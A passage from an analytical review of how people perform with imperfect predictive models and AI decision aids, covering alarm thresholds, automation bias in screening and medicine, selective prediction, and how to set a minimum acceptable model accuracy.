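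The sample can show how many events the model missed only if someone eventually finds out what happened in each case. Among 692 unflagged cases, the analyst's calls would confirm about 73 as events. If the model had missed nothing, her calls would still confirm about 69, and chance could easily produce a difference of four. If she instead followed up until she knew each outcome, she would typically find between two and 11 missed events in the sample, and could estimate that the model had missed between 20 and 110 in all. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to refute a claim that the model misses almost nothing.

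### How costs change the best rule

Predicting calm every time produces fewer errors than any rule in the first table. An analyst who checks anything must therefore believe that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, a check 0.1 and a miss M. The total costs with the better model are then

- predict calm and check nothing: 200M
- check flagged cases: 88M + 294 + 308
- check every case: 40M + 980 + 1,000

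The cheapest rule depends on M.

| Cheapest rule | Better model | Weak model | Chance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | M below 5.4 | M below 8.3 | M below 12.4 |
| Check flagged cases | 5.4 to 28.7 | 8.3 to 18.5 | never |
| Check every case | M above 28.7 | M above 18.5 | M above 12.4 |

As the model gets worse, the range in which filtering is the best choice shrinks from both ends, and it disappears when the model does no better than chance. An analyst with a weak model therefore needs to know fairly precisely how bad a miss is to justify checking only its flags. Apart from what she learns about the model's misses, it is best to check either all of the unflagged cases or none, because each additional case she checks changes the expected loss by the same amount.

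If misses are harmful enough (M above about 84 with the better model), she should reverse the usual procedure by acting on every flag without checking it and using her calls to check the unflagged districts. She would miss only 12 events but act on 3,626 false alarms. This might suit a minor precaution such as postponing a visit, but hardly an evacuation.

In practice, analysts may weigh misses and false alarms by the blame they expect for each. McClelland suggests that US terrorism analysts learned from the failed bombing of an airliner at Christmas 2009 that missing a threat brings far more blame than raising false alarms. Those who warn about weapons of mass destruction learned the opposite from the mistaken claims about Iraq. Two offices with the same model and base rate could therefore choose different rules, and neither rule might reflect how much harm each error does to the country.

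### Experiments on rare cancers

The calculations assume that the check works as well on rare events as on common ones, but people tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* concludes that this tendency could be a substantial cause of missed cancers in breast screening.

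People are commonly thought to miss more targets when targets are rare because they stop searching sooner and because they demand more evidence before they report one. Demanding more evidence is correct under Bayes' rule if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but stopping early loses information. If rarity reduced the hit rate of the unrest analyst's calls from 80% to 70%, she would find 98 events among the better model's flags instead of 112. A filter may reduce this effect slightly, because it raises the share of real events among the cases she checks from 2% to 4.5%.

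Kunar tested how best to combine human readers with software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, a breast X-ray. The participants were students with brief training, and each viewed 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. A cancer was present in 100 of the images. The software marked the cancer correctly in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in 20. It also marked a quarter of the 900 healthy images, so only 60 of its 305 marks were on a cancer.

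In the first experiment, students saw the marks either with the image or, on request, after making an initial judgement. The second experiment replaced the on-request condition with one in which students judged the image alone and then always saw the software's result.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: automatic | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: on request | 32% | 17% |
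| Experiment 2: automatic | 29% | no significant difference |
| Experiment 2: always shown after a first judgement | 21% | no significant difference |

Students asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and about equally often whether or not there was a cancer. On-request display did not change their overall d′, so it mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. If the averages in the table held for all 1,000 images, students would find six more cancers with automatic display than with on-request display, but raise 117 more false alarms. Automatic display would be the better choice only if a miss were at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

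The second experiment tests the advice that people should judge their own evidence before they see a prediction. Kunar recommends this order for all clinics because students missed fewer cancers without a significant increase in false alarms. But the benefit came mostly from images in which the software had marked the wrong place. Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so a student who believed a wrong mark on an image with a cancer elsewhere scored a hit. They also spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, so a careful new search seems unlikely. When the mark was correct, students missed 11% of cancers with the delayed display and 6% with the automatic one. Overall d′ did not differ between the two displays, so the case for judging first is weaker than it appears from the figures of 29% and 21%.

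Managers can also make rare events more common by planting known ones. Airports insert stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives staff regular feedback and measures how many threats they miss. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of breast screening, planted cancers led participants to find more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and they became no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Planted cases are therefore good for measuring a checker's hit rate, but they may also lower her threshold for raising an alarm.

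### Baggage screening and ignored alerts

Airport screeners do much the same job as an analyst who checks only for what the model predicts. Detection software draws a frame around possible explosives, and the screener decides whether the alarm is real. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners using such software and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 X-ray images, of which 12% contained a bomb, 6% a gun and 6% a knife. The software caught 75% of the bombs and had a false alarm rate of 7%, similar to how real systems perform.

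Every screener saw 32 wrong alarms. In one group these were all on harmless bags, in another they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and in the third they were half of each. Screeners missed more knives when the frame drew their attention to the wrong part of the bag. A flag can therefore weaken the check even when the case should be flagged. The unrest analyst might respond to a predicted riot by asking her contacts only about crowds, and not hear that a local garrison has mutinied.

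Huegli and colleagues suggest that airports consider sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, without asking the screener to judge the alarm first. This prevents screeners from mistakenly clearing a bag in which the software has detected a bomb, but staff must also search every bag that raises a false alarm.

The benefit of such aids may depend on the user's expertise. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) found that an aid that was right 75% of the time improved the performance of students but not of professional screeners. However, half of the bags contained a weapon, so the result may not hold for rare threats. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett included rare targets in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*. Their aids made participants better at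 telling targets from non-targets, but participants were less efficient on a measure that included response times.

People who receive many false alarms also begin to ignore alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that 122 airport screeners' willingness to follow an alarm depended on the share of alarms that were true. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. In another, by Bliss and colleagues, most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were true.

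That habit would make the unrest analyst miss nearly all the events that the better model correctly flags. If she followed up 4.5% of its flags because 4.5% of them are real, she would check 140 of the 3,080 and find about five events. Ignoring all the flags could still be right if a miss were only three or four times as bad as a false alarm. But frequent false alarms could lead her to ignore flags even when a miss would be 20 times as bad.

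Being able to check alarms reduces the cry-wolf effect, but less so for busy people. The unrest model's flags are also true less than half as often as the worst alarms that Manzey and colleagues tested. Graded alarms might help by showing which flags to check first. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey studied graded alarms combined with checking in two experiments, reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving staff clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are true. For the unrest analyst, such an instruction could state how many flags to check each week, starting with the highest scores, so that she does not check fewer after a long run of false alarms.

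## How far decisions worsen in practice when the model is wrong

Experiments on wrong predictions measure two effects that are easy to confuse: how much people's decisions worsen in the cases the model gets wrong, and how much their decisions change over all cases. In the running example, an ideal analyst who uses the weak model loses 15 percentage points of accuracy in the months when the model is wrong but gains 1.4 points overall.

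A large loss on the model's errors therefore doesn't prove that people trusted it too much, or that they would have done better without it. The average effect is

change in accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

where a is the share of cases the model gets right, G is the gain in those cases and L is the loss in the others. Some experiments measure only L. Others measure both but use far more wrong predictions than people would meet at work, so their averages say little about the average in practice.

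### The 70% crossover

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, looked for the accuracy below which an aid does more harm than good. They collected 16 studies that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. In all of them, people could see the raw information the aid used and knew the aid made mistakes. They scored each of 35 comparisons +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of +2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores against accuracy crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

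The threshold became a rule of thumb, and Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), put it at around 75% (a d′ of 1.35). They added that people may keep relying on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore its advice.

The US Federal Aviation Administration later needed such a threshold for a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, kept nine of the original studies, added three and replaced the scores with a finer measure, Cohen's d. Cohen's d (distinct from d′) is the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. Their fitted line crossed zero, where the aid makes no difference to performance, at 65% accuracy. This was close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from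 39% to 72%. The aid's accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in its effect.

All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group, on very similar simulated flying tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover. The table shows their results for aids that were 60% to 71% accurate.

| Task | Aid's accuracy | Effect of the aid (Cohen's d) |
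|---|---|---|
| Visual search, the only task | 67% | +2.9 and +3.2 |
| Driving, the only task | 71% | +1.1 |
| Helicopter flight, alongside other tasks | 70% | 0 and +1.0 |
| Air traffic control, the main task | 67% | +0.1 |
| Operating uncrewed aircraft, alongside other tasks | 64% | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| Aircraft flight, alongside other tasks, aid that misses events | 60% | −1.0 and +0.4 |
| Aircraft flight, alongside other tasks, aid that raises false alarms | 60% | −2.4 and −2.2 |

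Aids of nearly equal accuracy ranged from very helpful to very harmful. Workload may be part of the reason, since nine of the 12 comparisons on a secondary task were negative, but none of the 22 on a main or only task was. The type of error seems to matter too, since the last two aids in the table had different effects despite being equally accurate. Some of the effects are on response time, so a negative figure doesn't always mean worse decisions.

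More fundamentally, no single break-even accuracy can hold for every task. Someone who copies an aid breaks even when it is as accurate as she is, whether that is 55% or 95%. Someone who gives it only some weight breaks even at a lower accuracy. In the running example, the break-even point is about 55% for an analyst who treats the model as weak and 66% for one who treats it as strong. The break-even point also depends on the number of possible answers, because an aid that is right half the time is worthless when there are two equally likely answers but highly informative when there are 18.

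Accuracy can also depend on what the evaluator counts. The conflict-warning tool's accuracy was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for many pairs of aircraft that it had correctly left unflagged, and below the interval when they gave it no such credit. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs were worth counting. A model that predicts unrest raises the same problem if its developer counts every month without unrest in a stable country such as Switzerland as a success.

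Later experiments have found little harm near or below the supposed threshold. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were slightly more accurate with a 75% accurate AI than without one. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), students sorted shapes into two categories, sometimes alone and sometimes with one of two aids. One aid was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, which is no better than chance. In the second experiment, the 36 students were slower with the 50% aid, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from when they worked alone.

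The first experiment tested each aid in a separate session of 400 trials. The worthless aid seems to have lowered students' accuracy by about one percentage point on difficult shapes and less than half a point on easy ones. However, the researchers had excluded four of the 36 students for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But weak aids do harm because people follow them without looking, so excluding these students probably made people look more resistant to bad advice than they are.

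In the same experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy more when they came from the better aid, because students had learned to trust it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares this to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder. A better aid can therefore increase the loss on each wrong case and still improve decisions overall, since it is wrong less often, so the two effects need to be considered separately.

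An aid less accurate than its users can help them too. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012), 100 adults played a simulated battle. They had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous of three enemy units and the best of six artillery units to attack it. Participants were right about 83% of the time alone and 89% with an aid that was right 80% of the time. They always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

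Participants were less accurate when the advice was wrong. With an aid that never erred, they had been right 94% of the time. If they did equally well whenever the imperfect aid was right, they were right about 68% of the time when it was wrong, 15 points below their unaided accuracy. They could check the advice by clicking a button to see the distances between the recommended units. The researchers had chosen two groups with different variants of a gene, and the group that checked more often lost less accuracy when the advice was wrong. Genetic findings from samples of this size often fail to replicate, but the link between checking and catching errors is plausible whatever its cause.

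### Clinicians with a misleading AI

The best-known evidence on professionals comes from hospital medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard AI and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the AI's predictions.

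| Help received | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased AI worsened decisions by almost four times as much as the standard AI improved them. If a hospital's AI usually behaved like the standard model but sometimes like the biased one, the gains and losses would cancel out when about one patient in five received biased predictions. With explanations, that share would be about one in three. The second figure is uncertain because the improvement seen when the biased AI gave explanations could easily be due to chance.

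The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased AI relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still didn't recover most of their lost accuracy, even though these explanations should have made the bias easy to notice. They may not have understood the highlighted images, or may not have studied them.

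These clinicians took part in 2022 and early 2023, and the AI was a specialised diagnostic model, not one of today's general systems. The same group's follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), asked 259 clinicians in nine states to choose treatments as well as diagnoses. For the conditions that the AI got wrong, 62% of the clinicians' treatment decisions were correct without AI and 50% were correct with its predictions. This 12-point loss is close to the earlier 11, although the new study used ordinary errors instead of a planted bias. The follow-up doesn't show whether people respond differently to newer AI, because its model followed a design from 2022.

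*Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists used AI in 15 chest X-ray tasks. Here too, inaccurate predictions worsened performance, both overall and on half of the individual conditions. Years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance.

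The less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more from the AI, though they would have if they had used it ideally. This may be because they were also worse at telling when it was wrong. Managers therefore can't assume that a model will help their weakest staff most, or that senior staff are safe from its errors.

On the conditions the AI got wrong in the 2025 experiment, its predictions lowered doctors' accuracy by 10 points. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points, but there were only 66 of them, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was larger than chance would produce.

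### Hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong

A developer could try to reduce the harm from wrong predictions through selective prediction, in which the system answers only when it is likely to be right and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. Engineers have usually estimated the benefit by assuming that, when the system gives no answer, people decide as they would with no AI. Two experiments show that this assumption is unreliable.

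Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI was about 97% accurate on a balanced set of such images, but only 58% accurate on the 1% of images it would have passed to a person. The researchers selected 80 of those images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants saw some images with the AI's prediction, some with a note that the AI had deferred to them, some with both and some with neither.

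When participants saw neither the prediction nor the note, they were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they learned from it that the image was difficult and looked harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the note.

When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on the images the AI got right and fell by 8.7 on those it got wrong. At those rates, the AI would have had to be right on at least 63% of the images to avoid lowering accuracy overall. Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to errors that people and the AI shared. Without seeing the prediction, people already agreed with it on 70% of the images where it was right, which left little room for improvement, but on only 45% of those where it was wrong, which left more room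 for it to mislead them. They also followed the AI more when they were unsure.

In this experiment, predictions that were worthless on the chosen images caused an average loss of about two percentage points. Participants had good reason to expect better predictions, since the AI had been right on nine of the ten practice images. A model with an excellent worldwide record could mislead an unrest analyst in the same way if it performs at chance in her province.

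Jabbour and colleagues (2025) tested selective prediction with clinicians. For half of them, the AI hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician, but still showed its predictions for the patient's other possible conditions. The table covers only the conditions for which the system had identified the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
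|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns are false alarm and miss rates. Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their normal rate but did not reduce missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The conditions the AI did report may also have come to mind more easily.

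Jabbour and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards undertreatment, but the clinicians also seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment. If they had only become more reluctant to treat, they would also have given fewer unnecessary treatments. The d′ calculated from the rates in the table falls from about 0.75 without AI to 0.1 with the wrong predictions, and recovers only to 0.4 when the predictions are hidden.

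Fatigue might have contributed, since everyone did the three cases without AI first. Overall accuracy with hidden predictions (55%) was also not significantly different from accuracy without AI (62%). On the other hand, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system, but a real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and a weak model's estimates will probably be poor.

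Clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work lost 9 points when they saw the wrong predictions, and regained all 9 when the system hid them. Those who hadn't used such tools lost 12 and regained only 3. Experience with these tools may teach people how to interpret a missing prediction. But the experienced group also contained more doctors, men and older people, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

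### Child-welfare calls and face matching

Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff on a US child-maltreatment hotline used a computer's risk score to decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

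The hotline staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence that the faulty score did not reflect. The unrest analyst makes the same kind of cross-check with her field reports. However, the researchers measured how often staff followed wrong scores, not how many at-risk children they correctly identified. The result shows that staff could distinguish wrong scores from correct ones, but it does not show how accurate their decisions were or whether they were better than before the tool.

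Face matching has nearly the opposite problem. A border officer may have to decide, with advice from a facial recognition system, whether a traveller is the person in the passport photograph. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, reanalysed data from 101 people who compared pairs of faces, first alone and then with a simulated system. The system was right on 82 of 84 pairs (97.6%).

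Participants improved from 75.8% to 85.0% with the system's help, but they would have reached 97.6% by copying it. They still got about 12 or 13 of the 84 pairs wrong on average. At most two of those errors could have come from following the system's mistakes, so participants overturned at least ten of its correct decisions on average and could have corrected at most two wrong ones. Participants who said they would choose a computer over a person as a future partner improved by 12.9 points, and the others by 5.6. In a second experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, average performance again stayed below the system's, although a few participants reached 100%.

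Carragher and colleagues summarise earlier face-matching experiments in which people also moved towards a system's answer when it was wrong. The same person can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and the system's accuracy determines which causes more errors. With a system as accurate as this one, nearly all of the errors come from rejecting correct answers. If it had been right 60% of the time, most would have come from accepting wrong ones.

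These participants were not border officers, and real systems are now often right more than 99.9% of the time on good photographs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people use a very good aid than of how officers perform at any airport.

### Forecasting with a deliberately poor assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the unrest analyst's work, and it seems to show that a bad model does no harm. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then among the best language models, which was told to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group could consult the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

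The researchers measured the absolute error of each forecast, removed extreme values and divided by the spread of errors in the control group. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the poor one. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The table shows the results for each question and the error of each assistant's own forecast when the researchers asked it directly.

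| Quantity | Good assistant's own error | Poor assistant's own error | Control group | With good assistant | With poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
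| AI papers posted online | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question strongly affects the averages. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% relative to the control group and the poor one by 29%, a significant difference. There were only six questions, so a different set could change the ranking of the assistants again.

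Participants did not just copy the poor assistant. Its forecast of the number of flights was 46% too high, yet its users' forecasts were the most accurate of any group. They may have recognised some of its numbers as absurd, or got better ones by asking in their own words. Its errors may also have offset theirs. All six of its direct forecasts were too high, so it would have helped anyone whose guess was too low, as the most contrarian AI did in Byun and Wilder's experiment. On the exchange rate, however, its users did worse than the control group.

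The experiment can't show that a poor model is better than none, because nobody forecast without a model. Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a chatbot too, so that every group would spend time discussing the questions with one. The poor assistant also wasn't a low-validity model in the usual sense, because it had the same knowledge as the good one and could still supply useful facts about flights or share prices, even if its final numbers were biased.

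GPT-4-Turbo is now long outdated, and it had no internet access in this experiment. In Byun and Wilder's more recent comparison, GPT-5 did not improve statistically corrected human forecasts on ForecastBench. This suggests that some of the benefit in 2023 may also have come from correcting predictable human errors. But they combined the forecasts by formula, so their result doesn't show what a person would gain from talking with the AI.

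### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Critics can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiments, depending on whether they ask if AI helps people or if people add anything to AI.

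Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The studies above mostly fit this pattern. In the simulated battle, people using an aid slightly less accurate than they were did better than either alone. In face matching, people using a system far more accurate than they were did much worse than the system alone. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also did much worse than their 93% accurate aid.

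This finding is good news for users of weaker models, but it doesn't extend to models that are barely informative, since an AI can be less accurate than a person and still far better than chance. The experiments also predate current AI, which is more accurate than people on many more tasks than earlier models were.

Access to independent evidence explains some of the remaining differences. The hotline staff had information that the faulty scores lacked, whereas the people looking for animals had only the image the AI had already processed. But the clinicians in the 2025 study had the patient's history and physical exam results, neither of which the AI used, and still lost 12 points when it was wrong. They might have lost more without that information, but nobody tested this.

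Expertise has a less consistent effect. It gives people better evidence of their own, but the studies of radiologists and hospital doctors show that professionals also follow wrong predictions. Hotline staff may have benefited less from general expertise than from knowing their own cases. If so, an experienced analyst newly assigned to a province might be no better at catching the model's errors there than a junior colleague who has followed the province for years.

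People should find obvious errors easier to reject, and the forecasters did resist some of the poor assistant's wilder numbers, which is consistent with this. Errors are harder to spot in a yes-or-no prediction of unrest, because a wrong "yes" looks the same as a correct one. Carragher and colleagues note that obvious errors can also make people distrust a system's other answers, including the correct ones. An analyst who has seen the model predict a coup in Denmark may start ignoring its predictions for countries where it does well.

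In Rein and colleagues' data, harm was clearest when people were doing several things at once. Most of the later experiments gave participants one task and little else to worry about. The clinicians, for example, filled in an online survey that they could pause and resume, with no patient waiting. An analyst who has to forecast for 20 provinces by Friday will have less time to question each prediction, so the model's errors could reduce her accuracy more than these experiments suggest.

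## Setting a minimum acceptable validity

If the analyst's superiors want to write a minimum accuracy into the contract to buy a new unrest model, they can calculate it from their own analysts' performance. They can't use a figure from other people's tasks, because the 70% crossover does not hold from one task to the next.

### The accuracy needed for a given performance

Let a be the model's accuracy, Rc the probability that the analyst is right when the model is right, and Rw the probability that she is right when the model is wrong. Her accuracy with the model is then

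aided accuracy = a × Rc + (1 − a) × Rw

If Rc and Rw stay the same, each percentage point of accuracy that the model loses costs her Rc − Rw of a point. If her superiors require an accuracy of T, some school algebra gives the model they need:

minimum a = (T − Rw) / (Rc − Rw)

When T is the analyst's unaided accuracy, the result is the break-even validity.

The user of Lehner and colleagues' expert system is right 60% of the time alone but only 40% of the time after rejecting its advice, because she has less time left. Suppose she accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice. When the aid is right, she accepts its answer 70% of the time and finds the answer herself in 40% of the remaining cases, so her accuracy (Rc) is 82%. When the aid is wrong, she rejects its answer 70% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases, so her accuracy (Rw) is 28%. The aid must therefore be right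 (60 − 28) / (82 − 28), or 59%, of the time for her to do as well with it as alone.

| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Rc | Rw | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy needed for T = 65% | Accuracy needed for T = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 82% | 28% | 59% | 69% | 78% |
| 90% | 10% | 94% | 36% | 41% | 50% | 59% |

A model that is right 65% of the time would harm the first user, who cannot tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, and help the other two. The first user could lower her break-even point from 80% to 60% by copying every answer. If she instead accepted a random selection of less than a third of the answers, even a perfect model would leave her worse off, because she would waste so much time rejecting correct ones.

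Aided accuracy also can't exceed Rc. If the superiors wanted 85% from the second user, the formula would give a minimum validity of 106%. No model could get her to 85% unless she accepted more of its correct advice.

A cautious analyst can break even with a less accurate model than a trusting analyst needs, but she needs a more accurate one to reach an ambitious target. In the running example, an analyst who treats the model as weak breaks even when it is right 55% of the time, while one who treats it as her equal needs it to be right 59% of the time. To reach 75% accuracy, the cautious analyst needs a model that is right 76% of the time, and the trusting one needs 71%.

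### When copying the model would be better

If the superiors are also willing to act on the model's predictions directly, the analyst has to beat the model as well as her own unaided record. Setting aided accuracy equal to a gives an upper limit:

maximum a = Rw / (1 − Rc + Rw)

Above this accuracy, she would do better to copy the model. For the second user in the table, the limit is 61%, so she does better than both the model and herself working alone only if the model's accuracy is between 59% and 61%. The range for the third user is 41% to 86%, and the first user has no such range.

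Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than their first diagnoses in all seven studies, but more accurate than the AI in only three. Those were the three in which the clinicians' first diagnoses were already more accurate than the AI's.

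Changing the procedure can also lower the break-even point. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. When people were more accurate than the AI, advice could compete with the tree only if they were generally sceptical of the AI but good at spotting the rare cases where it was right and they were wrong.

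If both people have accuracy h and nobody's errors are related, the accuracy of this procedure is

h × a + [h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a] × h

This is greater than h whenever a is above 50%, so under this procedure any model better than chance improves accuracy, however good the analysts are. With the weak model and two analysts like the one in the running example, accuracy is 73.4%, compared with 70.5% for one ideal analyst using the model. But the second analyst is needed in 46% of months, and much of the improvement comes from her. If she read the same field reports as the first analyst and always reached the same conclusion, accuracy would fall back to 69.1%.

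### Unequal errors and the cost of checking

A minimum accuracy is not enough when a miss and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. For example, two models can both be right 60% of the time when unrest is as common as calm, even though the first has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and the second has rates of 50% and 30%. The table shows the analyst's own rates with each model if she moves her threshold by 0.4 towards its prediction, as she would with the weak model.

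| | Analyst's hit rate | Analyst's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| With the first model | 73.3% | 32.2% |
| With the second model | 67.8% | 26.7% |

The first model helps her if a miss is at least a third as bad as a false alarm, and the second helps only if a miss is at most about three times as bad. When unrest follows in just 2% of cases, there are many more chances for a false alarm, so these limits rise to about 16 times and 150 times. She could improve on both results by adjusting her thresholds to the costs, but her superiors would still have to specify hit and false alarm rates separately.

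The model's predictions also take up time that she could spend on more field reports. Her superiors can estimate how much accuracy she would have gained from those reports and add it to T. In the running example, each point of lost accuracy raises the required accuracy by 1 / (Rc − Rw), or 3.6 points. The weak model adds at most 1.4 points, so a loss of more than 1.4 points outweighs its benefit. Such losses can easily occur. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took 50% longer over each application when they had the weaker AI.

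### Why the threshold moves

The formula treats Rc and Rw as constants, but both depend on which cases the model gets wrong. Campagner and colleagues published counts that let us check how much this matters. The last two columns below give the break-even accuracy under different assumptions.

| Study | AI | Clinicians alone | Rc | Rw | Break-even, fixed Rc and Rw | Break-even, fixed gain and loss |
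|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 83% | 29% | 57% | 27% |
| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 80% | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% | 73% | 84% | 49% | 69% | 53% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 81% | 78% | 90% | 39% | 76% | 58% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 90% | 63% | 74% | 69% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 95% | 42% | 66% | 55% |

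The first method assumes that if the AI became worse, clinicians would do as badly on its new errors as they did on its existing ones. The second assumes that the new errors would lower clinicians' accuracy, compared with working alone, by as many percentage points as the existing errors did. For the ECGs, the two estimates are 30 points apart.

The clinicians' unaided accuracy explains the gap. It was only 33% on the ECGs that the AI got wrong, compared with 71% on those it got right. Seeing the AI's wrong answers lowered their accuracy by four points, from 33% to 29%, so Rw was low mainly because these ECGs were hard for the clinicians too. A worse AI would also make mistakes on easier ECGs, where clinicians would probably be right more than 29% of the time, so 57% is likely to be too high. But 27% is likely to be too low, because clinicians get more of the easier ECGs right unaided, and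 wrong AI answers could therefore change more correct answers. On the knee scans, where the AI's errors were only slightly harder than average for the radiologists, the two methods give nearly the same result.

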